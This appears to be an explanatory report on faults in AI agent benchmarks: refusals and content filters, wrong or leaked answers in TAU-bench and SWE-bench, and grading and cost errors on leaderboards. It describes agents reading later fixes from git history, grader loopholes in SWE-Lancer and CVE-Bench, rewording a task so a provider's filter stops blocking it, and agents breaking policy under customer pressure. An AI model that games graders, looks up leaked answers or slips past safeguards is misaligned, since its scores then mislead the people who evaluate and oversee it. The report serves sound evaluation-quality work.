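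Some models also didn't use the scaffold as intended. The prompt told them to call a tool on every turn, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two agents did so in fewer than half of their turns. Whenever a model replied without a tool call, the scaffold added a message asking it to continue. These messages used tokens and filled the context window, which may have lowered performance further.

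Two reasoning models from the first developer used almost no reasoning tokens, although the evaluators had set reasoning effort to high. The pass rate did not show this, just as it did not show the lost setting on Amazon Bedrock.

The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to scan for refusals and resignations. It was more reliable when it read one message at a time than when it read a whole transcript, because a refusal can be identified from a single message. The choice was different for Cybench, where the scanner had to determine whether the agent later attempted the task, which requires reading the messages that follow. An evaluator could therefore mark refusals message by message and then check whether the agent went on to make relevant tool calls.

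Scanning 90 transcripts of failed attempts cost about £30 for each statement the scanner looked for. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, though those of successful attempts are shorter and would cost less. The researchers only spot-checked the scanner's output, so its exact percentages are less certain than the counts of messages and tool calls.

Evaluators can now catch a fault like B4's before a run finishes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scanners* explains that Inspect can scan each transcript as soon as its episode ends. Inspect normally stores the findings separately from the evaluation log, so flagging hundreds of refusals doesn't change the score until someone acts on them.

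### Requests blocked by a filter

A provider's filter can prevent a model from working on a task even if the model would have complied. The prompt for one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 mentions "stealing" the weights of a neural network. OpenAI's content moderation rejected the prompt as a possible breach of its usage policy, so the model never properly started the task, and a score of zero on it is no evidence about the model's skill.

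The word "stealing" was probably the trigger. An evaluator could check by sending the same task with "recovering" in its place. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which draws on 2,390 examples from a student cyber-defence competition, found that models refused defensive requests with security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. It also found that telling the model the user had permission increased refusals. Adding a line such as "this is an authorised test" may therefore cause more refusals, so an evaluator should try the new prompt on a few tasks first.

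One provider's filter can block a task every time even though another provider's models can solve it, so looking for tasks that no model can solve will not reliably find these blocks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that no task remained unsolved in the corrected version 2.1, but that result does not rule out blocks affecting a single provider. Evaluators should therefore compare providers' pass rates on each task, and read the log wherever one provider's models score zero on a task that comparable models pass.

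How a blocked request appears in the log depends on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, an evaluator who monitors only errors will miss blocks by Anthropic's filter. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes blocks that return an error code, sometimes after part of the reply has arrived.

| What happened | What the log contains | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Ordinary text or a tool call, with a normal stop reason | Read transcripts or run a refusal scanner |
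| Anthropic's filter blocked the request | A successful response with the stop reason `refusal`, which Inspect records as `content_filter`, often with a category such as "cyber" | Count stop reasons |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks blocked the request | An error with the code `cyber_policy` | Count error codes, including those in crashed episodes |

These codes also distinguish a block from a rate-limit error, which needs a different fix because waiting and retrying rarely gets a request past a filter. Anthropic warns that a blocked request resent to the same model is usually refused again, and that a conversation will keep failing until the user removes or rephrases the message that triggered the filter. In an agent run, that message may be a tool result from many steps earlier.

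OpenAI's checks can also affect episodes that contain nothing suspicious. If an organisation's traffic exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke its access to the model. This applies to the whole organisation unless it sends a separate identifier for each end user. A batch of hacking tasks could therefore make later, harmless tasks fail. This would be visible in the timestamps, because after a certain time every request to that model would return the same error, whatever the task.

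UK AISI also describes an Inspect option, `fail_on_refusal`, that turns a filter's block into an error. To count blocked episodes, evaluators then have to let the run continue after errors. The option relies on the filter's stop reason, so it would not have caught B4's refusals, which were ordinary text in a tool call.

A fallback model makes blocked requests harder to count. When another Claude model answers a declined request, Inspect logs the fallback but not the category of the original refusal, because the API doesn't report that category. A log with no recorded refusals may still contain many requests that the tested model's filter declined, so evaluators need to count fallbacks too.

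A filter can also block a language model grader, since the grader may have to read the hacking commands the agent produced. The episode then has no valid grade, even if the agent solved the task. Evaluators should check the grader's stop reasons too.

### Refusals in the reported score

A refusal is a valid result when an evaluation measures what a deployed model will do. A company that wants an assistant for security work, for example, needs to know how often the model will decline. When an evaluation measures what the model can do, a refusal is a confounder, because it hides whether the model could have completed the task.

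Suppose an evaluator runs two models on 200 episodes each:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or blocked | 60 | 0 |
| Passed | 70 | 80 |
| Pass rate, all episodes | 35% | 40% |
| Pass rate, attempted episodes | 50% | 40% |
| Possible pass rate without refusals | 35–65% | 40% |

Model Y completes more tasks as deployed, but it is unclear which model is more capable. As with ungraded episodes, leaving out the refused ones may overstate Model X's capability, since a filter is probably more likely to block advanced attacks than beginners' exercises. The last row gives the bounds without any assumption about the refused episodes.

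If the range is too wide to be useful, an evaluator can narrow it by rewording the prompt or asking the provider for special access, then rerunning the tests with fewer refusals. OpenAI offers such access for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the evaluator must get approval and also enable the access for the request. Two evaluators testing the same model name can therefore get different refusal rates, so the log needs to record the access level with the rest of the resolved configuration.

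Repeating all the episodes under the new settings is better than repeating only those with a refusal. Some agents refuse only after working on a task for a long time and getting stuck. Repeating only the episodes with refusals gives these agents a second chance at tasks they were already failing, and combines results from two configurations in one score.

Counting refusals as failures can make an assessment of dangerous capabilities falsely reassuring, because someone with bad intentions may find a wording that the model accepts or use a version with weaker safeguards. But a score from a run with reduced safeguards would misrepresent what ordinary users can get the model to do.

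Even for ordinary users, the refusal rate depends on how they access the model. OpenAI applies different safeguards in its API and in Codex, so an API test doesn't show how often Codex will refuse. Evaluators making claims about what a deployed model will do should name the product and access level, and report the number of refusals and blocked requests separately from the score.

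## Wrong and leaked answers in TAU-bench Airline and SWE-bench

Even when an agent attempts a task in a working environment, its score can be wrong if the benchmark's answer is wrong or if the agent can see it. Evaluators have found both faults in TAU-bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. SWE-bench has also leaked answers, through the history of the code that agents work on.

### How TAU-bench Airline grades an agent

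*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which the agent talks to a customer played by a language model. In each of the 50 Airline tasks, the simulated customer has instructions, such as to move a flight to the next day and pay with a particular gift card. The agent has a policy document with the airline's rules, and tools for reading and changing a database of customers, flights and reservations. Each task also has reference actions, which are the tool calls that a correct agent would make. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that the reference actions produce.

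An agent can pass only if the customer's instructions, the policy, the database and the reference actions all agree, and in one task they don't. A customer wants to pay for three travellers with several certificates, but the policy allows only one certificate per reservation, so the agent has to book each person separately. The reference actions book seats for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, but the customer's companions are Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. An agent that books the right people fails because the final database state doesn't match the expected one.

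### Faults in half of the tasks

Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults like this in the logs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. The second group is the better clue, because a low pass rate may only mean that a task is hard, whereas more capable agents should rarely do relatively worse unless the task is faulty.

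They used these tasks to write a rubric for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge received the transcript of a failed episode, the policy and the reference actions. It reported a fault only if the agent had followed the policy, had reasonably done what the customer wanted, and had most likely failed because of the task itself. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty:

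| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference actions conflict with the policy | 9 | The agent must issue a certificate that the policy allows only after a change or cancellation |
| Ambiguous instructions to the customer | 8 | The instructions mention a "wasted" certificate without defining the term |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

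The manual check mattered because many of the judges' flags were wrong. Together, the two judges flagged 39 of the 50 tasks, and the researchers rejected 14 of those. They confirmed only 66% of GPT-5's flags and 73% of Claude's. At least one judge had flagged each of the 25 confirmed tasks, so the researchers may have missed faults in the 11 unflagged tasks if they looked at those less closely.

The judges also read only failed episodes, so this procedure can find tasks that unfairly fail an agent, but not tasks that an agent passes without deserving to.

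### The pass^k metric

Kirgis and colleagues used pass^k, a metric that Yao and colleagues proposed, to measure the effect of the faults. Pass^k is the probability that an agent passes a task in all of $k$ independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. An agent that passes each task 90% of the time has a pass^5 of $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. The metric is much stricter than the UK AI Security Institute's measure for its hacking tasks, which counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

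If task $i$ has $n_i$ attempts, of which $c_i$ passed, the estimate over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n_i}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt passed. Suppose $k$ is 2 and an agent passes three of its four attempts at a task. Four attempts form six pairs, and three of them contain only passes, so the task contributes $3/6 = 0.5$. Squaring the pass rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, which is too high on average because it can count the same successful attempt twice.

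With five attempts and $k = 5$, there is only one possible group, so the task contributes 1 if all five attempts passed and 0 otherwise, even if four passed.

### Why the average doubled

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by nearly half.

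The success rate roughly doubled mostly because the number of tasks halved. A rate of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 successes, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10.0. The 25 excluded tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4 successes, an average success rate of 1.6%.

The average over any 25 of the tasks could not have exceeded $10.4/25 = 41.6\%$. An evaluator who deleted the 25 lowest-scoring tasks without checking them for faults would have ended up with an average between 40.0% and 41.6%. The rise in the score is therefore not evidence that the excluded tasks were faulty, but the manual check is good evidence that they were. Because of those faults, half of the tasks gave agents almost no chance to earn credit reliably, so the old average understated their skill.

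The agents' average would be 40% over all 50 tasks only if corrected versions of the 25 removed tasks were about as hard as the tasks that remained. It would be 20% if the agents never passed a corrected task five times in a row, and 70% if they always did. The corrected tasks may well be harder, since a complicated request gives the person writing the reference actions more chances to make a mistake.

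The choice of metric also makes the effect look larger. HAL publishes the ordinary accuracy of 13 agents on all 50 tasks (in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*) and on a subset of 26 (in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*). The subset leaves out 24 tasks, one fewer than Kirgis and colleagues exclude. Average accuracy is 44% on the full set and 62% on the subset, or 1.4 times as high. If both tables cover the same agents, those agents passed the excluded tasks about 25% of the time. At that rate, an agent would pass a task five times in a row about once in a thousand tries, which is why the same tasks look almost impossible under pass^5.

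An agent that failed all 24 excluded tasks could score at most 52%, but four of the 13 agents scored higher, so the faults did not make every excluded task impossible. When an instruction is ambiguous, an agent sometimes happens to choose the interpretation that the reference actions assume. When the reference actions break the policy, an agent can pass by breaking it too, so some of these passes reflect worse behavior than a failure would.

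Excluding the tasks also left HAL with fewer tasks to compare agents on. The gap between the best and worst agent widened from 37.5 to 51.0 points, but cutting the test from 50 tasks to 26 increased the standard error of a score by roughly the same factor, about 1.4. The shorter test is fairer to the agents, but by this rough measure it separates them no better.

### Repairing the tasks instead

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon repaired the tasks instead of excluding them. They reviewed every task in the Airline and Retail parts of TAU-bench, corrected reference actions and added detail to the customers' instructions. They found too little detail in 31 of the 50 Airline instructions and 53 of the 115 Retail ones. For example, a customer might be told to pay with "the credit card" but have two cards on file, only one of which the benchmark accepts.

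They then ran three models on both versions of Airline. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 9.2 |

We can partly tell from these results how well agents do on repaired tasks, which excluding the tasks left open. GPT-5 gained the equivalent of about 17 tasks and Qwen3 fewer than 5, so it would be wrong to assume that every agent does equally well on them.

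GPT-5 had the lowest of the three scores on the original tasks and the highest on the repaired ones. The original order is unreliable because, with 150 episodes per model, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3 on the repaired tasks is much larger than that error. The faults had hidden a real difference between these two models, whereas the repairs to Terminal-Bench hardly changed the order of its agents.

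Some of the gain may come from the repaired tasks being easier as well as correct, since a customer who gives fuller instructions leaves the agent less to find out. The original scores also correspond to whole numbers of passes out of 150 episodes, but the repaired scores do so only out of 147, which suggests that one task was missing from the repaired runs. One task can change a score by at most about 2 points, much less than the gains in the table.

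In Retail, the repairs raised the same models' scores by only 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that annotation errors had limited scores to about 92% in Retail and about 70% in Airline.

The repairs also changed how much SABER, the safeguard that the paper proposes, improved scores. SABER has the agent ask the customer for confirmation before changing the database, reminds the agent of the rules at that point, and trims old context. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original Airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the repaired ones, probably because asking for confirmation helps an agent recover details missing from the customer's instructions, and the repairs had already supplied those details. For Qwen3 and Claude, the gain was larger on the repaired tasks, so the faults did not bias the measured gain in one consistent direction.

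### Where the two audits disagree

Kirgis and colleagues discovered the Amazon audit only after finishing their own, so the two are a useful check on each other. Of the 50 Airline tasks, both audits flagged 20, including the one with Liam Wilson, and both accepted 21. They disagreed on the other 9, of which Kirgis and colleagues flagged 5 and the Amazon audit flagged 4. If the two sets of flags were unrelated, the audits would agree on about 25 tasks rather than 41.

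This is good agreement, but the nine disputed tasks are 18% of the benchmark, much more than the gap between neighbouring agents on a leaderboard. The audits may disagree partly because they defined faults differently. Cuadron and colleagues list some corrections that only remove a search or a calculation from the reference actions. These calls don't change the database, so removing them can't change a grade that depends on the final state.

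An evaluator who excludes tasks should therefore publish each excluded task's number and the reason for excluding it, so that readers can recalculate the scores with the disputed tasks included. The evaluator should also finalize the exclusions before anyone looks at how they affect a particular model's score.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some TAU-bench tasks have the opposite problem and pass agents that have shown no skill. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether only an agent with the skill being tested can solve a task, whether the grade shows that the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report known weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found task flaws in seven, grading flaws in seven and reporting gaps in all ten.

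In 19 of the 50 Airline tasks (38%), the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves it unchanged, so it passes all 19 tasks. Its score of 38% is higher than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. In Retail, only 6% of the tasks have this weakness.

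In another 2% of the Airline tasks, the grader checks the agent's replies for certain text from the database. An agent that copies the entire database into its reply would pass those too, for a total of 40%.

Zhu and colleagues say this overestimates performance by 38%. That is true for the empty agent, whose score should be zero. A capable agent that looks up the ticket, reads the rule and refuses has earned its pass, so its score may be inflated little or not at all. A real agent's score is inflated by episodes in which it gave up, got confused or stopped early on a task that happened to require no change. An evaluator can find these episodes in the log by checking whether the agent looked up the reservation and told the customer why it was refusing.

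An agent that tries to help can even score below the empty one. On HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, 13 of the 26 entries have an accuracy below 38%. Some of them may have lost points because episodes never reached the grader, but agents also lose points for granting requests they should refuse. This penalty is reasonable in customer service, where a wrongful refund costs more than no action. However, a score of 40% on this benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the agent passed.

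Kirgis and colleagues looked at this difference in 13 of the 25 tasks they considered sound. In these 13, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the policy roughly four times as often. The empty agent would never break it, so an evaluator needs to report resistance to persuasion together with the pass rate on tasks that require a change.

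The Amazon repairs probably did not remove the weakness. According to the published list of corrections, about as many Airline tasks changed from requiring a change to requiring none as the reverse. An empty agent would therefore still pass more than a third of the repaired tasks. A simple precaution is to run an empty agent on any benchmark that compares final states and report its score beside the others.

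### Test tasks among the worked examples

Developers often put a few solved examples in an agent's prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. TAU-bench's official code includes a few-shot agent that reads its examples from a file. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 running this agent with several models for HAL before they analyzed the logs with Docent and found that the file contained tasks from the test itself.

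Kapoor and colleagues discarded every result from this agent, and HAL's public leaderboard removed its entries on December 8, 2025. They do not say how many of the 50 tasks were in the file or how far the leak raised the scores. The leak's effect could be estimated from the logs by comparing this agent with one that had no examples. If the examples helped only by showing good practice, they should raise the pass rate about equally on tasks inside and outside the file. If the gain is much larger on tasks in the file, the difference between the two gains is an estimate of the leak's effect.

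Tasks with wrong reference answers can help detect leaks. If a customer asks for a seat for Liam and the agent passes by booking one for Evelyn Wilson, it has probably seen the reference actions, because it had little other reason to choose Evelyn. An evaluator who knows which answers are wrong can search the log for agents that reproduce those mistakes. Passing by guessing at an ambiguous instruction is much weaker evidence of a leak.

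Searching the example file for the text of each test instruction could have caught this leak before HAL spent any money. An exact search takes seconds but would miss reworded examples.

### Later fixes in SWE-bench's code history

SWE-bench builds its tasks from bugs that programmers have fixed in open-source projects. The agent receives the code as it was before the fix, and tests check whether the agent's own fix works. If the git history in the container includes versions from after the fix, the agent can look up the solution. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents reached a later version of the code through the git logs, but they give no figure for the effect on scores.

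Other researchers can measure the effect if the logs are public, and the SWE-bench leaderboard has begun to release them. They would start by searching the tool calls for commands that display the repository's history. Many of these commands are legitimate, since programmers often read old changes to understand a bug. A command reveals the answer only if its output includes the later fix, so the logs must contain the tool results as well as the commands.

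The researchers would then count how many of those episodes passed. A leak that appears only in failed episodes cannot have raised the score. Let $N$ be the number of tasks, each with one attempt, $P$ the number of passes and $L$ the number of passes in which the agent had seen the fix. Without the leak, the score $S$ would have been in the range

$$\frac{P-L}{N} \le S \le \frac{P}{N},$$

provided that the failed episodes would still have failed. With 500 tasks, 350 passes and 15 passes after a look at the fix, the range is 67% to 70%. The true value depends on how many of the 15 bugs the agent would have fixed unaided. To find out, an evaluator would have to delete the later versions from the containers and run those tasks again, several times each.

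Nobody can rule out a leak through training from the public logs. A model that was trained on the later fix may reproduce it without running any suspicious command. A submitted fix that closely matches the original is therefore ambiguous on its own, but a tool result that displays the original fix is direct evidence of a leak.

SWE-bench also accepts some wrong answers because its tests are incomplete. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that found agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 7.7% in the smaller SWE-bench Lite, without a correct fix. They add that these errors make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. Evaluators can correct this fault by re-grading the submitted code with better tests, but they need to rerun the agents to correct for the history leak.

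### From finding a fault to measuring it

Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of faults in several other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | Correctness about 31 points too high |
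| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts empty replies to some tasks | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Scores 28 points too low |

The figures measure different things. The SWE-Lancer figure describes what an agent could do by cheating, whether or not any real agent did. The 28 points on OSWorld are one agent's loss, and they equal the share of broken tasks (13 of 46). The loss would be that large only if the agent solved all 13 tasks once they were repaired, which is possible but optimistic for tasks it could not attempt properly.

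CVE-Bench provides firmer evidence because the researchers corrected its grading and compared the results. The benchmark tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. An agent passes if it succeeds at any one of several attacks.

In one of these attacks, the agent sends a database a command to pause if a guess is true, and learns from the delay whether the guess was right. The grader looked for the word `SLEEP` in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this raised measured performance by 32.5%.

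Another attack requires the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had been contacted, and the agent could contact it directly because both were on the same container network. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept succeeding at this attack in trial runs. After they blocked the agent's direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

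Together, the corrections removed 33 percentage points of overestimation, according to the paper, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The separate effects add up to more than 33, but this need not be an error. An agent needs only one successful attack to pass, so an episode that exploited both loopholes would still have passed after the researchers closed one. Evaluators who fix several faults should therefore measure the combined effect instead of adding the separate ones.

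## Grading and record-keeping errors on public leaderboards

A leaderboard with sound tasks and correct reference answers can still be wrong because of errors in the software that triggers the grader, adds up costs and stores results. Liu looked for such errors in HAL and in τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, by recomputing results from files that both projects publish, which did not require running any agents. HAL's files include 380 encrypted archives of its runs, which anyone can open with a script from its website.

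Even carefully built leaderboards can contain these errors. Kapoor and colleagues designed HAL's shared harness partly to eliminate common implementation bugs, and spent about $40,000 on 21,730 episodes to validate it. Liu still found three errors in HAL, and a fourth problem in how τ²-bench re-grades old results.

### Episodes that never reached the grader

HAL's TAU-bench Airline leaderboard still lists two of the scaffolds HAL ran: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose agent. In March 2026, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page ranked o4-mini at high effort first of 26 entries with Tool-Calling, at 56%, and 24th with the Generalist, at 18%. Across the nine models that HAL ran in both scaffolds, the Generalist trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points on the 41 tasks whose reference actions read or change the database. A reader could easily conclude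 from these results that general-purpose scaffolds are bad at customer service.

Liu traced the gap to how the Generalist ends its conversations. TAU-bench grades an episode only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop code. The Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Unless it has transferred the customer, there is usually no stop code, so the grader never compares the databases and HAL stores a zero.

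According to Liu, 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes reached the grader, but only 51% of the Generalist's did. The Generalist's ungraded episodes end with a message to the customer after a median of nine actions, which is far below any step limit, so a step limit did not end them.

Liu then graded the missing episodes by replaying the agent's own actions in the version of TAU-bench that HAL used. The Generalist's pass rate on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and its 13-point deficit became a tie:

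| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

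The Tool-Calling figures include the same re-grade, which changed them by at most 2.5 points. The ranking of the two scaffolds changes for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each Generalist figure is based on 40 to 82 episodes. At a pass rate of 40%, that gives a standard error of about 5 to 8 points, so the small gaps that remain are mostly noise.

Liu most emphasises the direction of the change, which favours the Generalist for every model. The size of the change is more informative than its direction, which was almost guaranteed because grading an episode that already counts as zero can only raise the score.

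Dividing the Generalist's published score by the fraction of episodes graded would have given $0.30 / 0.51 \approx 59\%$, well above the actual 43%. This estimate is too high because the Generalist passed only $(0.43 - 0.30)/0.49 \approx 27\%$ of the episodes the grader had missed, compared with 59% of those it had scored.

### Passes with an untouched database

Some of the recovered passes are weak evidence of the agent's skill, because an agent that does nothing also passes a task whose reference actions only look things up. Tool-Calling's graded episodes already include these passes, so a fair comparison has to count them for the Generalist too.

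Tasks that require a write, meaning a change to the database, are the stricter test because an agent that leaves the database untouched fails them. On these tasks, the Generalist's pass rate rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The gain came from 23 ungraded episodes that HAL had recorded as failures even though the agent had solved the tasks. Liu found the required write among the agent's tool calls in every one.

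Liu's per-model figures for 613 Generalist episodes imply that the re-grade added nearly 80 passes. The 23 passes on write tasks are about 30% of that gain, or roughly 4 of the 13 percentage points. The other 9 points come from tasks that an agent can pass without changing anything. Liu does not report Tool-Calling's pass rate on write tasks alone, so the overall tie doesn't show that the two scaffolds are equally good at changing reservations.

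Re-grading can't remove the other differences between the scaffolds. They have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in the system prompt, while the Generalist must read it from a file. A tie between them shows that the published gap was not evidence against general-purpose scaffolds, but it doesn't measure the effect of generality alone.

Liu tested the re-grading method on episodes that already had a grade. Replaying only the agent's own actions reproduced the recorded result in 97% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist's mismatches were recorded passes that failed in the replay, so the corrected score of 0.43 is more likely to be too low than too high.

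### Costs counted twice

Kapoor and colleagues designed HAL to compare agents by cost as well as accuracy. For each benchmark, HAL plots a Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If the cost figures are wrong, the frontier can include the wrong agents.

HAL records model calls with a tracing library, which makes an entry for each layer of software that handles a call. If a scaffold uses a wrapper around the provider's client library, one call produces two entries, one nested inside the other, with the same response and token counts. HAL added up all the entries, so it counted the cost of the call twice.

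Liu compared HAL's reported usage totals with the totals for top-level log entries only. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had a reported total exactly twice the top-level total, and 46 had a correct one. The other 18 had some other ratio or could not be compared. HAL's reported usage matched the sum of all entries in 133 of the runs, which is strong evidence that double-counting was the cause. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 had a doubled cost.

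HAL doubled some costs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, so the error can change the order of the agents by cost. On SciCode, all ten runs with the simplest scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two scaffolds were listed at about twice their true cost. This made the simplest scaffold look cheaper, relative to the others, than it was.

Suppose agent A passes 50% of the tasks for $30 and agent B passes 48% for $40. A is better on both measures, so B is not on the frontier. If the harness mistakenly records double the cost for A only, at $60, B looks cheaper but slightly less accurate and joins the frontier.

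In one affected row, the leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort with the Tool-Calling scaffold at $149.98, but the actual cost was $74.99. The same model and effort level with the Generalist scaffold is listed at $140.28, so the two scaffolds appear to cost about the same. If the Generalist figure is correct, Generalist actually cost nearly twice as much as Tool-Calling.

The error also casts doubt on HAL's finding that a general scaffold was cheaper than a specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons, since Liu's cost audit covered both benchmarks. The count could change once HAL recalculates the costs. Correcting a doubled cost could also reduce HAL's ninefold cost difference between two web agents to about 4.6-fold, but would not eliminate it.

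Kapoor and colleagues had noticed the duplicate entries and removed them from the transcripts for their log analysis, but the code that calculated costs still included them. Anyone who finds a duplicate in one part of a pipeline should therefore check every other calculation that uses the same log.

### Grader actions in the agent's record

TAU-bench's environment keeps a list of every action it executes. To find the correct final state, the grader resets the database and runs the reference actions through the same environment, which adds them to the same list. HAL then saves that list as the agent's actions.

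To separate the two sets of actions, Liu extracted the agent's tool calls from the raw model outputs and matched them, in order, to the saved list. Any saved action without a matching tool call must have come from the grader. Grader actions appeared in 68% of the 2,334 public Airline records. In 58 records, the agent had not called any tools, but the saved list contained the entire reference solution.

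Liu also replayed the saved lists to check whether they reproduced the recorded grades. Among records whose reference solution has at least two database actions, they did so 70% of the time, and 92% of the time after Liu removed the grader's actions.

When leaderboard records contain steps that no agent took, researchers who count actions will overestimate how many the agents performed, and a model trained on the records may learn from the false steps. A reviewer could also mistake an agent's failure for a grading fault when the record appears to contain the correct solution but shows a score of zero.

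The extra actions can also make it look as if answers leaked. If a search for leaks finds the wrong booking for Evelyn Wilson in one of HAL's saved lists, the grader may have made that booking, rather than the model. The search is reliable only if it checks the tool calls in the model's own output.

The grader's actions usually come at the end of the list, but deleting the end of every record does not always remove them. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the grader ran immediately and the harness then added the agent's closing message, leaving the grader's actions in the middle.

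Liu's first audit missed 73 graded Generalist episodes because it looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. Those episodes are about 12% of the 613 on the 41 tasks, so the original count would have put the graded fraction near 39% instead of 51%. Liu corrected the figures on November 2, 2026.

### Re-grading with a changed grader

An old score and a new one may differ because the grader changed between the two runs, which is called grader drift. Re-grading the old transcripts can remove this difference, but only if the new code reads the old files correctly and the evaluator re-grades the transcripts behind every score in the comparison.

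τ²-bench provides a command for re-grading saved episodes. Liu used it with four versions of the software and combined old grading code with new task data, and vice versa, to find out which of the two had changed the scores.

| Part of τ²-bench | What changed | Notice to users | Effect of the re-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrections to the grading code | The changelog warned that old and new scores were not comparable | One model moved from ninth to a tie for fifth |
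| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | The changelog listed the fixes but gave no warning about comparability | Scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The re-grading command rebuilt the wrong environment for four files | Warnings about individual calls, but no error | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a proper correction. The developers said the fixes could only raise scores, though one corrected reference value might be an exception, and Liu found no passes that became failures. Regrading still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the leaderboard's 17 submissions, and Gemini 3 Flash moved up from ninth place.

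Liu uses the case to argue that even an announced fix can reorder a leaderboard. It can, but the new order is presumably more accurate, and the developers published the scores before and after the change. The correction is mainly a problem when someone compares a new score with an old one from a paper or an outdated copy of the leaderboard.

The airline change was easier to miss. The database and policy stayed the same, but the new criteria changed the grades of 77 of the 800 episodes in four older files, some to pass and others to fail. Many of these changes cancelled out in the average scores. The files averaged 200 episodes each, so a 7-point drop is a net loss of about 14 passes. Regrading also reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

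The new airline criteria may be better than the old ones, since many of the original TAU-bench Airline tasks were faulty. But an evaluator can't compare a file graded under the new criteria with one graded under the old criteria.

The telecom failure came from a check on the agent's name. In this part of τ²-bench, customers have their own tools, such as phone controls. In solo mode, there is no simulated customer and the agent uses both sets of tools. The re-grading command treated a run as solo mode only if the agent had one particular name, but four of the files came from a closely related agent with a different name.

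For those four files, the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Each call to one of these tools returned a "not found" message, and the replay continued without the change the call should have made. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the agent whose name the command recognised kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drop.

Liu calls the telecom failure silent because the command raised no error and printed a normal-looking score. But it also printed a warning for each mismatched call, and most evaluators would investigate a drop from 99% to 17%. The failure is easier to miss when a script runs the command and saves only the final number. The airline scores changed by a few points, which is harder to spot in the results.

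### Confirmation and remaining errors

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a maintainer replied that the HAL team had reproduced all three in its own archive and had added notes to the leaderboard. According to the notes, some costs are too high by varying amounts, the Generalist's scores are lower bounds and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and users should remove the reference actions before analysing the saved actions.

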